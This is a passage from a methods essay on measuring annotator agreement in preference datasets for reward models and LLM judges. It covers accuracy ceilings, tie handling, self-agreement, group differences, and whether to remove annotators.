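Only the study of reasoning paths clearly passes 0.667. All three annotators agreed on 70 of its 100 pairs, and the researchers conclude that the labels are "objectively decidable rather than a matter of taste". High agreement is weak evidence for that, since annotators who share a taste or follow the same detailed instructions will also agree.

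A project that required agreement of at least 0.667 would have to reject most published preference data. That would make little sense if its only goal were to rank systems.

### How the choice of comparisons changes the figure

Suppose annotators agree on 60% of close comparisons and 90% of clear ones. If half the comparisons are close, overall agreement is 75%. If 80% are close, the same annotators working with the same care agree on 66% overall (0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 90%).

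Gaps of roughly this size occur in practice. Stiennon and colleagues found that researchers agreed about 65% of the time when both summaries came from the same model, and about 80% of the time when one came from a weaker model and the other from a person. Agreement reached about 95% on comparisons they had discussed, but those labels were not independent. Agreement also varies by topic. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Fleiss' kappa was 0.503 for reports on law and regulation and 0.348 for reports on the arts.

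The same applies when the project compares people with an automated judge. In the slide study by Fan and colleagues, a language model scored each slide. The annotator's choice scored higher 75% of the time when the slides came from different AI setups, but only 65% of the time when the same model and software had made both slides by different methods.

A project could exploit this to pass a cut-off. With the annotators in the example, reducing close comparisons from 50% to 22% of the set would raise agreement from 75% to 83%, and the coefficient to about 0.67. The labels would look more reliable, but the project would have discarded many of the comparisons needed to test whether a new model is slightly better than the old one.

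A change in the mix of comparisons can also hide an improvement. Suppose a project rewrites its instructions, and agreement rises from 60% to 62% on close comparisons and from 90% to 92% on clear ones. In the same month, the developer starts comparing successive versions of one model, so close comparisons go from 50% to 73% of the total. Overall agreement falls from 75% to 70%. Weighting close and clear comparisons equally in both periods would show a rise from 75% to 77%.

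To do this, a project needs a definition of "close" that does not depend on the labels themselves, such as whether both responses came from the same model, and it should check that the definition works. *STATe-of-Thoughts* sorted pairs of arguments by how far apart a language model judge had scored them. People agreed 58% of the time when the gap was small, 52% when it was medium and 58% when it was large, so the pairs that the judge scored far apart were evidently no clearer to people than the pairs it scored close together.

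### How accurate a model could be

The accuracy ceiling for a reward model or automated judge is usually higher than the rate of human agreement, because a model that always picks the more popular response will match a random annotator more often than another random annotator would. Developers often treat the two as equal. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* treats its 71.4% human agreement as the ceiling, and *BLUEX v2* describes human agreement as the "practical ceiling" for its marking scheme.

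For one comparison, let d be the share of annotators who prefer the more popular response minus the share who prefer the other. If opinion splits 80 to 20, d is 0.6. A predictor that picks the more popular response matches a random annotator with probability (1 + d)/2, which is 80% here. No predictor can do better without knowing who the annotator is. By the formula in the second section, two random annotators match each other with probability (1 + d²)/2, or 68%.

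Averaging over all comparisons gives

agreement a = (1 + mean of d²)/2

accuracy ceiling = (1 + mean of d)/2.

Since d lies between 0 and 1, d² is never larger than d, so the ceiling is at least a. And since the square of an average never exceeds the average of the squares, the mean of d is at most √(2a − 1). Therefore

a ≤ accuracy ceiling ≤ (1 + √(2a − 1))/2.

| Agreement between annotators | Lowest possible ceiling | Highest possible ceiling |
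|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 72% |
| 70% | 70% | 82% |
| 73% | 73% | 84% |
| 80% | 80% | 89% |
| 90% | 90% | 95% |

The ceiling equals a when people are either unanimous or evenly split on every comparison. It reaches its upper limit when every comparison has the same split. Of the three projects with 68% agreement in the second section, the ceiling is 68% for the one with close calls and 80% for the other two.

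The formula assumes two options, no ties, and a predictor without access to the annotator's identity. In the two-tastes project, a model that had learned each annotator's style could match each one 100% of the time.

For the research reports, 71.4% agreement allows a ceiling anywhere from 71% to 83%. The researchers attribute most of their own model's remaining errors to ambiguous comparisons. They may be right, but at 65.7% the model could be anywhere from 6 to 17 points below the best possible accuracy. Similarly, Ouyang and colleagues had reward models that predicted the labels of their own training annotators 72.4% of the time, almost exactly the rate at which annotators matched each other. It would be easy to conclude that there was nothing left to learn, but the ceiling could have been as high as 84%. (For annotators outside the training data, accuracy was 69.6%.)

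Extra labels can narrow the range of possible ceilings. When Stiennon and colleagues used the most common choice of three annotators instead of one annotator's choice, agreement with researchers rose from 72% to 77%. A vote of three is a predictor, so the ceiling for matching a researcher was probably at least 77%. Assuming annotators and researchers had the same tastes, agreement would have stayed at 72% if opinion on every comparison had been either unanimous or evenly split, and risen to 78% if opinion had been equally one-sided on every comparison. The observed 77% is much closer to the second case, though the paper gives no margin of error for the rise.

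Any project with at least four labels on each comparison can run a similar check by predicting each label from the majority of the others. If annotators split 80–20 on every comparison, the majority of three labels correctly predicts a fourth 74% of the time, and the majority of nine correctly predicts a tenth 79% of the time. In the close-calls project, both figures would be 68%. Three labels per comparison are not enough, because the two used to predict the third either agree or cancel out, and the accuracy then equals a.

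### When a judge matches people better than they match each other

In a study by Fan and colleagues, annotators gave 4,270 labels, of which 2,990 named a winner. The judge, GPT-5.4, scored each slide out of 100, and the higher-scoring slide was the annotator's choice 72.4% of the time. Averaging the scores from three runs raised this to 75.1%. On the 154 pairs of slides that more than one person had labelled, the annotators agreed with each other only 59.1% of the time.

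A judge with no special insight can exceed human agreement just by sharing the majority's taste, as in the 80–20 example above, so a higher agreement figure doesn't show that the judge is better than a person.

Here the gap is slightly too large for that explanation alone. Human agreement of 59.1% implies a ceiling of 71% for the judge, and the judge exceeded it. Chance could account for the difference, because with only 154 pairs the true human figure could be as high as 67%, which would raise the ceiling to 79%. The shared pairs may also have been closer in quality than the rest.

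The treatment of ties is a more serious problem. The judge's 72.4% excludes ties, which made up 30% of the labels, but the paper does not say whether the human figure of 59.1% excludes them too. When the researchers counted ties as a third label, the judge matched people only 51% to 53% of the time, depending on how small a score gap they treated as a tie. If the human figure also includes ties, people matched each other more often than the judge matched them.

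The paper also reports that the judge's agreement reaches 91% when its scores for a pair differ by at least ten points, and compares this with the same 59%. This compares the judge's agreement on its easiest cases with people's agreement on a mix of easy and hard ones. A fair comparison would use people's agreement on the same high-gap pairs.

Using a majority label as the standard makes the judge look better still, because a majority label contains less individual variation. In *STATe-of-Thoughts*, people matched each other 56% of the time, and a judge matched the majority 72% of the time. A judge needs no special ability to produce a gap like this. If 67% of people preferred the same argument in each pair, they would match each other 56% of the time, but a judge that always chose the more popular argument would match a majority of three 75% of the time.

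Averages have the same effect. The two experts in *What Users Cannot See* had a kappa of only 0.40 when they rated how far a response endorsed the user, but two language models reached 0.63 and 0.65 against the average of the experts' ratings. The paper sensibly warns against taking this as evidence that the models outperformed the experts.

A better test compares the judge with one person at a time, on the same comparisons and with the same rule for ties, and then compares those people with each other. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test of a language model that extracted details about annotation from research papers. The model matched individual people on 74.8% of details, and people matched each other on 79.2%. But alpha was slightly higher between the model and people (0.602) than between people (0.585). The two statistics probably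 disagree because alpha was averaged over many kinds of detail, some with very uneven labels. Either statistic alone would make the result look more settled than it is.

### What to report beside the figure

Kunilovskaya and colleagues then used the model to check how well researchers described 2,667 annotation tasks in 1,603 papers published at major language-processing venues between 2018 and 2025.

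| Detail reported | 2018–2021 (766 tasks) | 2022–2025 (1,901 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Any agreement statistic | 34% | 42% |
| Number of labels on each item | 69% | 63% |
| Training for annotators | 13% | 21% |
| Released guidelines | 20% | 40% |

The first row uses the paper's counts of tasks without an agreement statistic, 502 in the earlier period and 1,103 in the later one. The paper's own percentages (55.7% and 48.3%) are lower because their denominator is the number of statistics listed, and some tasks have several. Some of the omissions are not oversights, since agreement can't be measured when only one person labels each item and is hard to define when people write free text. On the other hand, the researchers found papers by searching for words such as "human evaluation", which probably favours papers that describe their annotation well.

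Papers that used people to evaluate models reported fewer details than papers that built datasets. This is unfortunate for preference labels, because evaluations often depend on comparing two systems.

The survey had no category for how researchers counted ties, though this can change a result more than the choice between kappa and alpha. Researchers should state their rule for ties, along with the tie rate and the coding of responses that earlier sections recommend reporting. They should also explain how they chose the shared comparisons, and report agreement separately for close and clear ones. If they removed annotators for disagreeing with the rest, they should give the figure with and without them.

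The figure should also come with a margin of error and the number of comparisons and labels it is based on. A project that uses human agreement as a target for a model should report the range for the accuracy ceiling and say whether it scored the model against individual or majority labels. For 73% agreement on 400 comparisons, the four-point margin of error widens the ceiling's range beyond the one in the table, to about 69–87%.

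## Finding the source of disagreement and deciding what to do about it

If annotators choose the same response 70% of the time, researchers can learn a good deal about the other 30% from the labels they already have. They can read the comparisons on which annotators disagreed and check whether the disagreement comes from particular people or groups. To separate mistakes from stable differences in taste, they usually have to show annotators some comparisons twice.

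### Reading the comparisons that split

When annotators split on many comparisons, reading a random sample of 100 or so is more practical than reading them all. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, annotators were not unanimous on about 2,400 of 5,651 comparisons. Agreement by topic shows where to look first. In that project, Fleiss' kappa was 0.476 for science and technology but 0.371 for daily life.

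The sample should include some unanimous comparisons, and the person reading it shouldn't know which ones they are. If ambiguous prompts are just as common among the unanimous comparisons, ambiguity probably isn't causing the disagreement. Other faults are easier to spot, such as a factual error that only one person noticed or instructions that don't mention length.

Annotators can also explain their choices, but their explanations are weak evidence. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people choose one response from each of several pairs of AI responses. The page asking for their reasons showed each person a rejected response as their choice four times. People noticed only 9% of these swaps. One participant chose an answer linking the name Lucifer to the planet Venus, then, after a swap, praised the other answer as specific and accurate, although it called Lucifer a planet. People's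 reasons for swapped responses were similar in length and timing to their reasons for real choices.

Asking annotators whether each response is acceptable may be more useful than asking them to choose one. In the Malaysian study by Chua and colleagues, participants accepted more than one of the three responses in 225 of 321 judgements (70%). On a prompt about showing solidarity with Gaza at work, all three participants accepted a pragmatic answer, and two also accepted one that weighed moral principle against career obligations. They might have disagreed if they had been forced to choose between those two answers.

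The study is less convincing about how much support for other responses is lost by naming a single winner. On 44 of the 107 prompts, responses tied for the most support, so the apparent lead of one response position depends partly on how the researchers broke ties. All three participants accepted two or more responses on 23 prompts (21%), little more than the 18% or so expected from independent judgements. Chua and colleagues also assigned prompts at random, so people unfamiliar with a regional issue may have judged the responses to it.

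### Comparing each annotator with the others

The next step is to calculate how often each annotator matches the others, leaving that annotator's own label out of the labels used for comparison. Suppose Carla clicks at random, while Ana and Ben each pick the better response 80% of the time. Carla matches each of them 50% of the time, but she matches the majority label of all three 66% of the time because her own vote decides the majority whenever Ana and Ben differ.

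A careless annotator also lowers colleagues' average agreement, especially in a small group. Ana matches Ben 68% of the time, but including Carla, who is careless, lowers Ana's average to 59%. In a group of nine careful annotators and one who clicks at random, the careful ones would average 66% and the random one 50%. If each person labels 90 comparisons in groups of three, each average has a margin of error of about eight points, which is usually small enough to spot the random clicker but too large to rank the other nine.

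Random clicking is unlikely to produce agreement far below 50%. If eight people always favour one style and two always favour the other, each of the eight agrees with the other nine 78% of the time on average, and each of the two only 11%. A figure that low suggests a strong minority taste, a person who has misread the question and is picking the worse response, or software that has reversed the labels.

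Recording how often each annotator picks each side is also useful. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, individual experts chose image A between 52.8% and 70.0% of the time. If the order is random, a figure like 70% could indicate a habit of favouring one side.

### Comparing agreement within and between groups

Average agreement can hide a division between groups. Suppose a project's annotators come from two groups of equal size, with 85% agreement within each group and 55% between them. If the population is large, two annotators picked at random are equally likely to come from the same group or different groups, so overall agreement is (85% + 55%) / 2 = 70%. A second project in which every pair of annotators has 70% agreement would have the same average, but only the first project has a reason to consider a separate model for each group.

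A project can group annotators by known characteristics, such as region or training, or by how similarly they label. Grouping by similarity will produce groups that look cohesive even when the differences are random. A project that uses this method should therefore form the groups on half the shared comparisons and measure agreement on the other half.

Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, compared groups of raters in the chatbot safety dataset DICES-350. They excluded 19 raters whom the dataset's makers considered unreliable, leaving 104. For each group, they divided Krippendorff's alpha within the group by a similar statistic for agreement between the group and everyone else. A ratio above 1 means that members agree more with each other than with outsiders.

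| Group | Agreement within | Agreement with others | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.26 |
| Latine raters | 0.215 | 0.189 | 1.14 |
| White women | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.75 |
| Asian women | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.54 |

To test these ratios, the researchers repeatedly shuffled the demographic profiles among raters and recalculated the results. Each rater's labels stayed together, so the test accounts for each rater having judged many conversations. All four ratios in the table were significant at the 5% level, but only the one for White men remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Age and gender alone showed no significant differences.

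Agreement was low even among White men, so most of the disagreement was not between this group and the rest. White men were more cohesive largely because they chose "safe" nearly three times as often as "unsafe". The groups of White men and Asian women each had only nine people. The low ratio for Asian women suggests that the category combines people with quite different views.

The ratio should be reported with the two figures behind it, because correcting for chance can change it substantially. In the 85% and 55% example, the ratio of percent agreement is 1.5, but after chance correction the figures are 0.70 and 0.10 and the ratio is 7. Prabhakaran and colleagues also acknowledge that a group difference could come from poor training in one pool of raters rather than from a difference in values.

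### What repeated comparisons add

When annotators label the same comparison more than once, we can estimate how much their settled preferences differ. Let x be the probability that a particular annotator chooses the first response in a comparison. The average of x over annotators is the vote share, p.

If the annotator's two answers are independent, they match with probability x² + (1 − x)², which equals 1 − 2x + 2x². Averaged over annotators, self-agreement is therefore

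1 − 2p + 2 × (mean of x²).

Two different annotators match with probability 1 − 2p + 2p². Subtracting this from self-agreement leaves

self-agreement − agreement between annotators = 2 × (mean of x² − p²) = 2 × variance of x.

The average gap across comparisons is therefore twice the average variance between annotators in their probability of choosing the first response.

If self-agreement is 85% and agreement between annotators is 70%, the gap is 0.15 and the average variance is half that, 0.075. The square root of the variance is 0.27, so annotators' probabilities typically differ from the vote share by about 27 percentage points. In the slips project, where everyone has the same probability, the gap is zero. In the two-tastes project, the gap is 0.32 (100% − 68%) and the variance is 0.16.

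Even with careful labelling, annotators would still disagree on about a fifth of comparisons because their tastes differ. This estimate assumes that every annotator has a firm preference and slips equally often on every comparison. Dividing the chance-corrected agreement between annotators by their chance-corrected agreement with themselves then gives the agreement without slips, which is 0.40 / 0.70 = 0.57, or 79% raw agreement.

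These estimates need many repeats. With 200 repeats and 400 independent pairs of labels, the margin of error on the 15-point gap is about seven points. The repeated comparisons should also come from the same mix as the comparisons shared between annotators, since easier repeats would widen the gap.

Memory of the first answer widens the gap too. If annotators remember a share m of their answers and simply repeat them, true self-agreement is

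(observed self-agreement − m) / (1 − m).

If annotators remember a fifth of their earlier answers, an observed self-agreement of 85% corresponds to a true rate of 81%, and the estimated variance between annotators falls from 0.075 to 0.056. If they remember half, true self-agreement is 70%, and the gap between self-agreement and agreement with other annotators disappears. Changes in taste between sessions have the opposite effect, because they lower self-agreement and make real differences between people look smaller.

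Wu's experiment suggests that people often don't remember which response they chose moments earlier. But some participants who didn't report a swap gave reasons that fitted their original choice, so they may have remembered more than they could report.

Accounting for annotators' inconsistency with themselves can greatly change a model's measured performance. In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) estimated each annotator's stable opinions and compared a model's predictions with those. On a task of detecting toxic comments, the model's score fell from 0.95 to 0.73, on a scale where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is a perfect score.

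Few projects have the self-agreement data that such corrections need. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) measured self-agreement in language models and found that one model, Qwen 3, chose the same winner in all three runs on only 61% of chatbot comparisons. Turning off random sampling makes a model give the same answer each time, but it did not make Qwen 3 more accurate on a separate test of factual consistency. Accuracy was 79.2% with sampling off, 79.4% for a normal run, and 80.6% for the majority answer from three runs.

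### Telling a careless annotator from a consistent minority

Agreement with others and self-agreement are most useful together. Suppose two new annotators, David and Elena, join the project.

| Annotator | Self-agreement | Agreement with others | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 88% | 74% | Careful, with common tastes |
| Carla | 87% | 46% | Careful, with less common tastes |
| David | 52% | 50% | Clicks at random or has no preference |
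| Elena | 99% | 60% | May follow a simple rule, such as picking the longer response |

A check based only on agreement with others would flag both Carla and David. Repeated comparisons can tell them apart, but can't show whether Elena reads the responses or just picks the longer one. The project needs comparisons where the longer response is obviously worse to test that.

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per annotator. If a project requires the same choice on at least 15 of 20 repeats, about 2% of annotators who click at random will pass, and about 7% of those who repeat their own choices 85% of the time will fail. The project should therefore look more closely at annotators who fail rather than remove them automatically.

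Comparisons repeated to check an annotator's consistency should have a clear winner, because a careful person may change their mind about a close call. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, for example, people were more likely to make the same choice again when their preference was strong than when it was slight. That study had only seven or eight repeats per person, too few to judge any individual.

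*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) presents a statistical model that estimates both how often each annotator labels carelessly and which label each group of annotators would give each item. In simulations with two groups split 80–20, its estimates of annotators' reliability correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for an older method that assumes a single correct label. The simulations favour the new model because they share its assumption that everyone in a group has the same true opinion.

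### Circular choices as a second check

A project can also check annotators' self-consistency without repeating any comparison, if they have compared all three pairs among three responses to a prompt. An annotator who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has circular preferences. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (Amidei, 2020) proposes measuring self-consistency by the share of these three-response sets that contain no circular preferences. Because no comparison is repeated, annotators can't reuse a remembered answer, and the project doesn't need a second session.

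An annotator who clicks at random passes this test 75% of the time, because two choices on each of three pairs give eight possible patterns, and six of them have a consistent order. With ties allowed, 13 of 27 patterns are consistent, or 48%. Amidei therefore considers the measure unsuitable for forced choices.

Checking whether an annotator's preferences are transitive can still work with forced choices, but it takes more data. An annotator who slips on 20% of comparisons will be consistent on 84% of triples, only nine points above chance. They will agree with themselves on 68% of repeated comparisons, which is 18 points above chance. Distinguishing this annotator from someone clicking at random therefore takes nearly three times as many triples as repeats, and each triple needs three labels.

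Annotators may also make circular choices for legitimate reasons, such as preferring A to B for accuracy, B to C for tone and C to A for brevity. Amidei warns that the test is less suitable for broad criteria such as overall quality, which many preference projects use. Annotators who consistently hold a minority view will pass the test, but so will someone who always picks the longest response.

### Inconsistency in two public datasets

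Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many labels don't reflect real preferences, and they looked for evidence in PRISM and PluriHarms. Both analyses used ratings instead of choices between two responses. PRISM participants scored chatbot responses, and 100 PluriHarms participants rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. The researchers found pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points.

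| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent pairs | 136 of 683 (20%) | 240 of 673 (36%) |
| Median annotator's own rate | 56% | 37% |
| Average difference in score | 23.7 points | 16.3 points |

These rates probably overstate inconsistency. Only 65 of the 136 PRISM pairs had identical responses, and an annotator can reasonably score different responses differently. The PluriHarms figures come from just seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers judged that in four of those pairs, one prompt was more harmful than the other.

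A narrower analysis of PluriHarms, using seven pairs of prompts, is more informative. On the three pairs treated as equivalent, an annotator's two scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One person gave 100 to one request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another. On the other four pairs, annotators rated the milder prompt as more harmful by over 15 points in 7.9% of cases. Together, these cases make up 11.6% of the observations. One researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, so another might get different figures.

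For PRISM, the strictest test used 44 cases in which one person gave the same response, from the same model to the same prompt, two scores at least 15 points apart. The two scores differed by 35 points on average.

| Researchers' interpretation | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No real preference | 25 (57%) | A reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Preference formed on the spot | 14 (32%) | A neutral answer on whether Kanye is a good role model scored 87 and 54 |
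| Confusion or inattention | 4 (9%) | A response that only repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 |
| Real but unsettled view | 1 (2%) | Agreement with a political statement scored 63 and 85 |

These cases don't indicate how often people change their scores, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent. The researchers also based their interpretations partly on subject matter. They put all 18 cases involving greetings and similar exchanges in the first category because they thought nobody could have a real preference about such exchanges. Participants were rating turns in longer conversations, so the surrounding conversation could have affected some scores.

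The paper claims that filtering out inconsistent annotators flipped the majority judgement of harm for 18.6% of prompts. The researchers measured consistency without repeat ratings, by comparing how much each annotator's ratings varied within a theme, such as privacy, with how much they varied within random sets of that person's ratings. By this measure, someone who sees real differences between two privacy prompts looks less consistent than someone who rates them the same.

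The less variable half of annotators gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average. In simulations with five annotators per prompt, using only this half flipped the majority on 17 prompts, and using only the more variable half flipped it on 11. This is good evidence that the choice of annotators affects the result, but weak evidence that the excluded annotators had no real opinions. A random half would be a useful comparison, since the majority among five labels on a close prompt can easily change by chance.

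Ghafouri and colleagues also respond to the objection that a better statistical model could absorb the noise, arguing that an absent preference needs different treatment from an unstable one. They answer the argument that errors average out by noting that systematic errors may not. They doubt that inattention explains all the inconsistencies, because some remain among people who pass attention checks, and they vary with wording and content. This last reply is only partly convincing, since people who pass an attention check may still pay less attention to a greeting than to other content.

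The objection about cost is easier to answer, since in their example, repeating 5% of 10,000 ratings at $0.50 each adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how common the problem is across preference data, or whether filtering would improve reward models.

### Matching the remedy to the cause

The checks above help a project separate disagreement that it should fix, which Kraus and Kroll call noise, from disagreement that it should record.

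| What the checks show | What to try first | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Splits cluster on unclear prompts or criteria | Rewrite the instructions | Relabelling, and perhaps replacing preferences with a rule |
| One person is inconsistent on clear comparisons | Retrain, then remove if necessary | Relabelling that person's share |
| Some people missed a checkable error | Discuss and adjudicate | Labels are no longer independent |
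| Everyone slips occasionally | Collect more labels | At least two extra labels per comparison |
| Opinion is divided on particular comparisons | Keep the vote share | About ten labels per comparison |
| Stable groups want different things | Model the groups separately | Information about annotators and enough labels from each group |

In the hate speech study by Röttger and colleagues, detailed instructions raised agreement sharply, but probably by replacing personal views with a rule. Having annotators label the same items twice before an instruction rewrite and twice after it can help a project tell whether the rewrite had this effect or reduced careless errors. Suppose self-agreement starts at 85% and agreement between annotators at 70%. If these rise to 93% and 75%, people are making fewer errors but still have different tastes. If self-agreement stays at 85% and agreement between annotators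 rises to 80%, the instructions have brought people's choices closer together, which is useful for a content policy but defeats the purpose of a survey of tastes.

Retraining makes sense when an annotator's self-agreement is low on clear comparisons, and a new set of repeated comparisons can show whether it worked. Screening annotators by background is unlikely to help. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, political and psychological traits explained little or none of the variation in their inconsistency measure among 97 PluriHarms annotators.

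Discussion can raise agreement quickly. Haldar and Hockenmaier cite a set of summary ratings in which experts' kappa rose from 0.41 in the first round to 0.71 in the second. The higher kappa doesn't show that the second-round ratings are more accurate, particularly if the experts knew each other's scores. Adjudication works best when someone can point to evidence, such as a wrong date. The project should keep the original labels and calculate agreement from them.

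Collecting more labels helps with accidental errors, but developers may not notice that they need more. When Wu trained reward models on data with 10% of the labels deliberately reversed, accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points. When the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps were reversed, the models learned almost nothing, while reversing the 30% with the largest gaps did much less damage. This suggests collecting extra labels for close comparisons, although the test was harsher than real annotation, where people guessing on a close comparison would be right about half the time.

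If annotators' opinions really are divided, the vote share is a better training target than the majority label. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024) cites studies in which keeping disagreement made models more accurate and their confidence a better match for their accuracy. But vote shares include annotators' mistakes as well as their opinions, and Zhang and colleagues' reward models were about equally confident whether annotators agreed or disagreed on a comparison, even when trained on every label.

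The evidence for modelling groups separately is mixed. Ivey and colleagues used their method to estimate each demographic group's labels for politeness and offensiveness, then trained models on those estimates. For politeness, these models predicted the spread of ratings better than models trained on majority labels or on all the individual labels, but for offensiveness there was no significant difference. Offensiveness ratings varied a great deal, but apparently not by demographic group.

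Small groups also need many labels. In the simulations, five labels per item were enough for 92% accuracy about a group that made up 30% of annotators, but a group that made up 10% needed more than 15. With five random annotators, an item has a 59% chance of getting no label from the smaller group. Recruiting more people from that group is cheaper than collecting more labels from everyone. The developer must also decide which users get which model and, unless it forms the groups from annotators' labels, store personal information about annotators.

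### When removal raises agreement

Removing annotators or comparisons almost always raises the agreement figure, whether or not the labels have improved. Two projects with ten annotators each can both have 64% agreement for different reasons. In one, nine people pick the better response 80% of the time and the tenth chooses at random. In the other, eight people always favour one style and two always favour the other.

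If each project removes the annotators who agree least with the rest, agreement rises to 68% in the first and 100% in the second. But the second project reaches 100% by removing two consistent annotators, and it loses its only record of what a fifth of its annotators wanted. Projects should therefore decide whom to remove by checking whether annotators give the same answer when a comparison is repeated and choose the better response when it is obvious, not by how often they agree with the majority.

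Dropping comparisons on which annotators disagree has a similar effect. If three random annotators label each comparison in the two-tastes project, 20% of labels favour the less popular style. Keeping only the unanimous comparisons raises agreement from 68% to 100%, but the share of labels favouring that style falls to 1.5%. A reward model would then be trained on data containing almost no evidence that anyone likes that style.

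Even when all annotators have the same tastes, the 100% agreement on unanimous comparisons overstates how often a new annotator would agree. In the slips project, a new annotator would match the existing labels on those comparisons only 79% of the time.

Filtering by the strength of each person's preference doesn't penalise anyone for disagreeing with others. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* kept only the 291 strong preferences out of 673, so it did not test its model on the close choices people often face.
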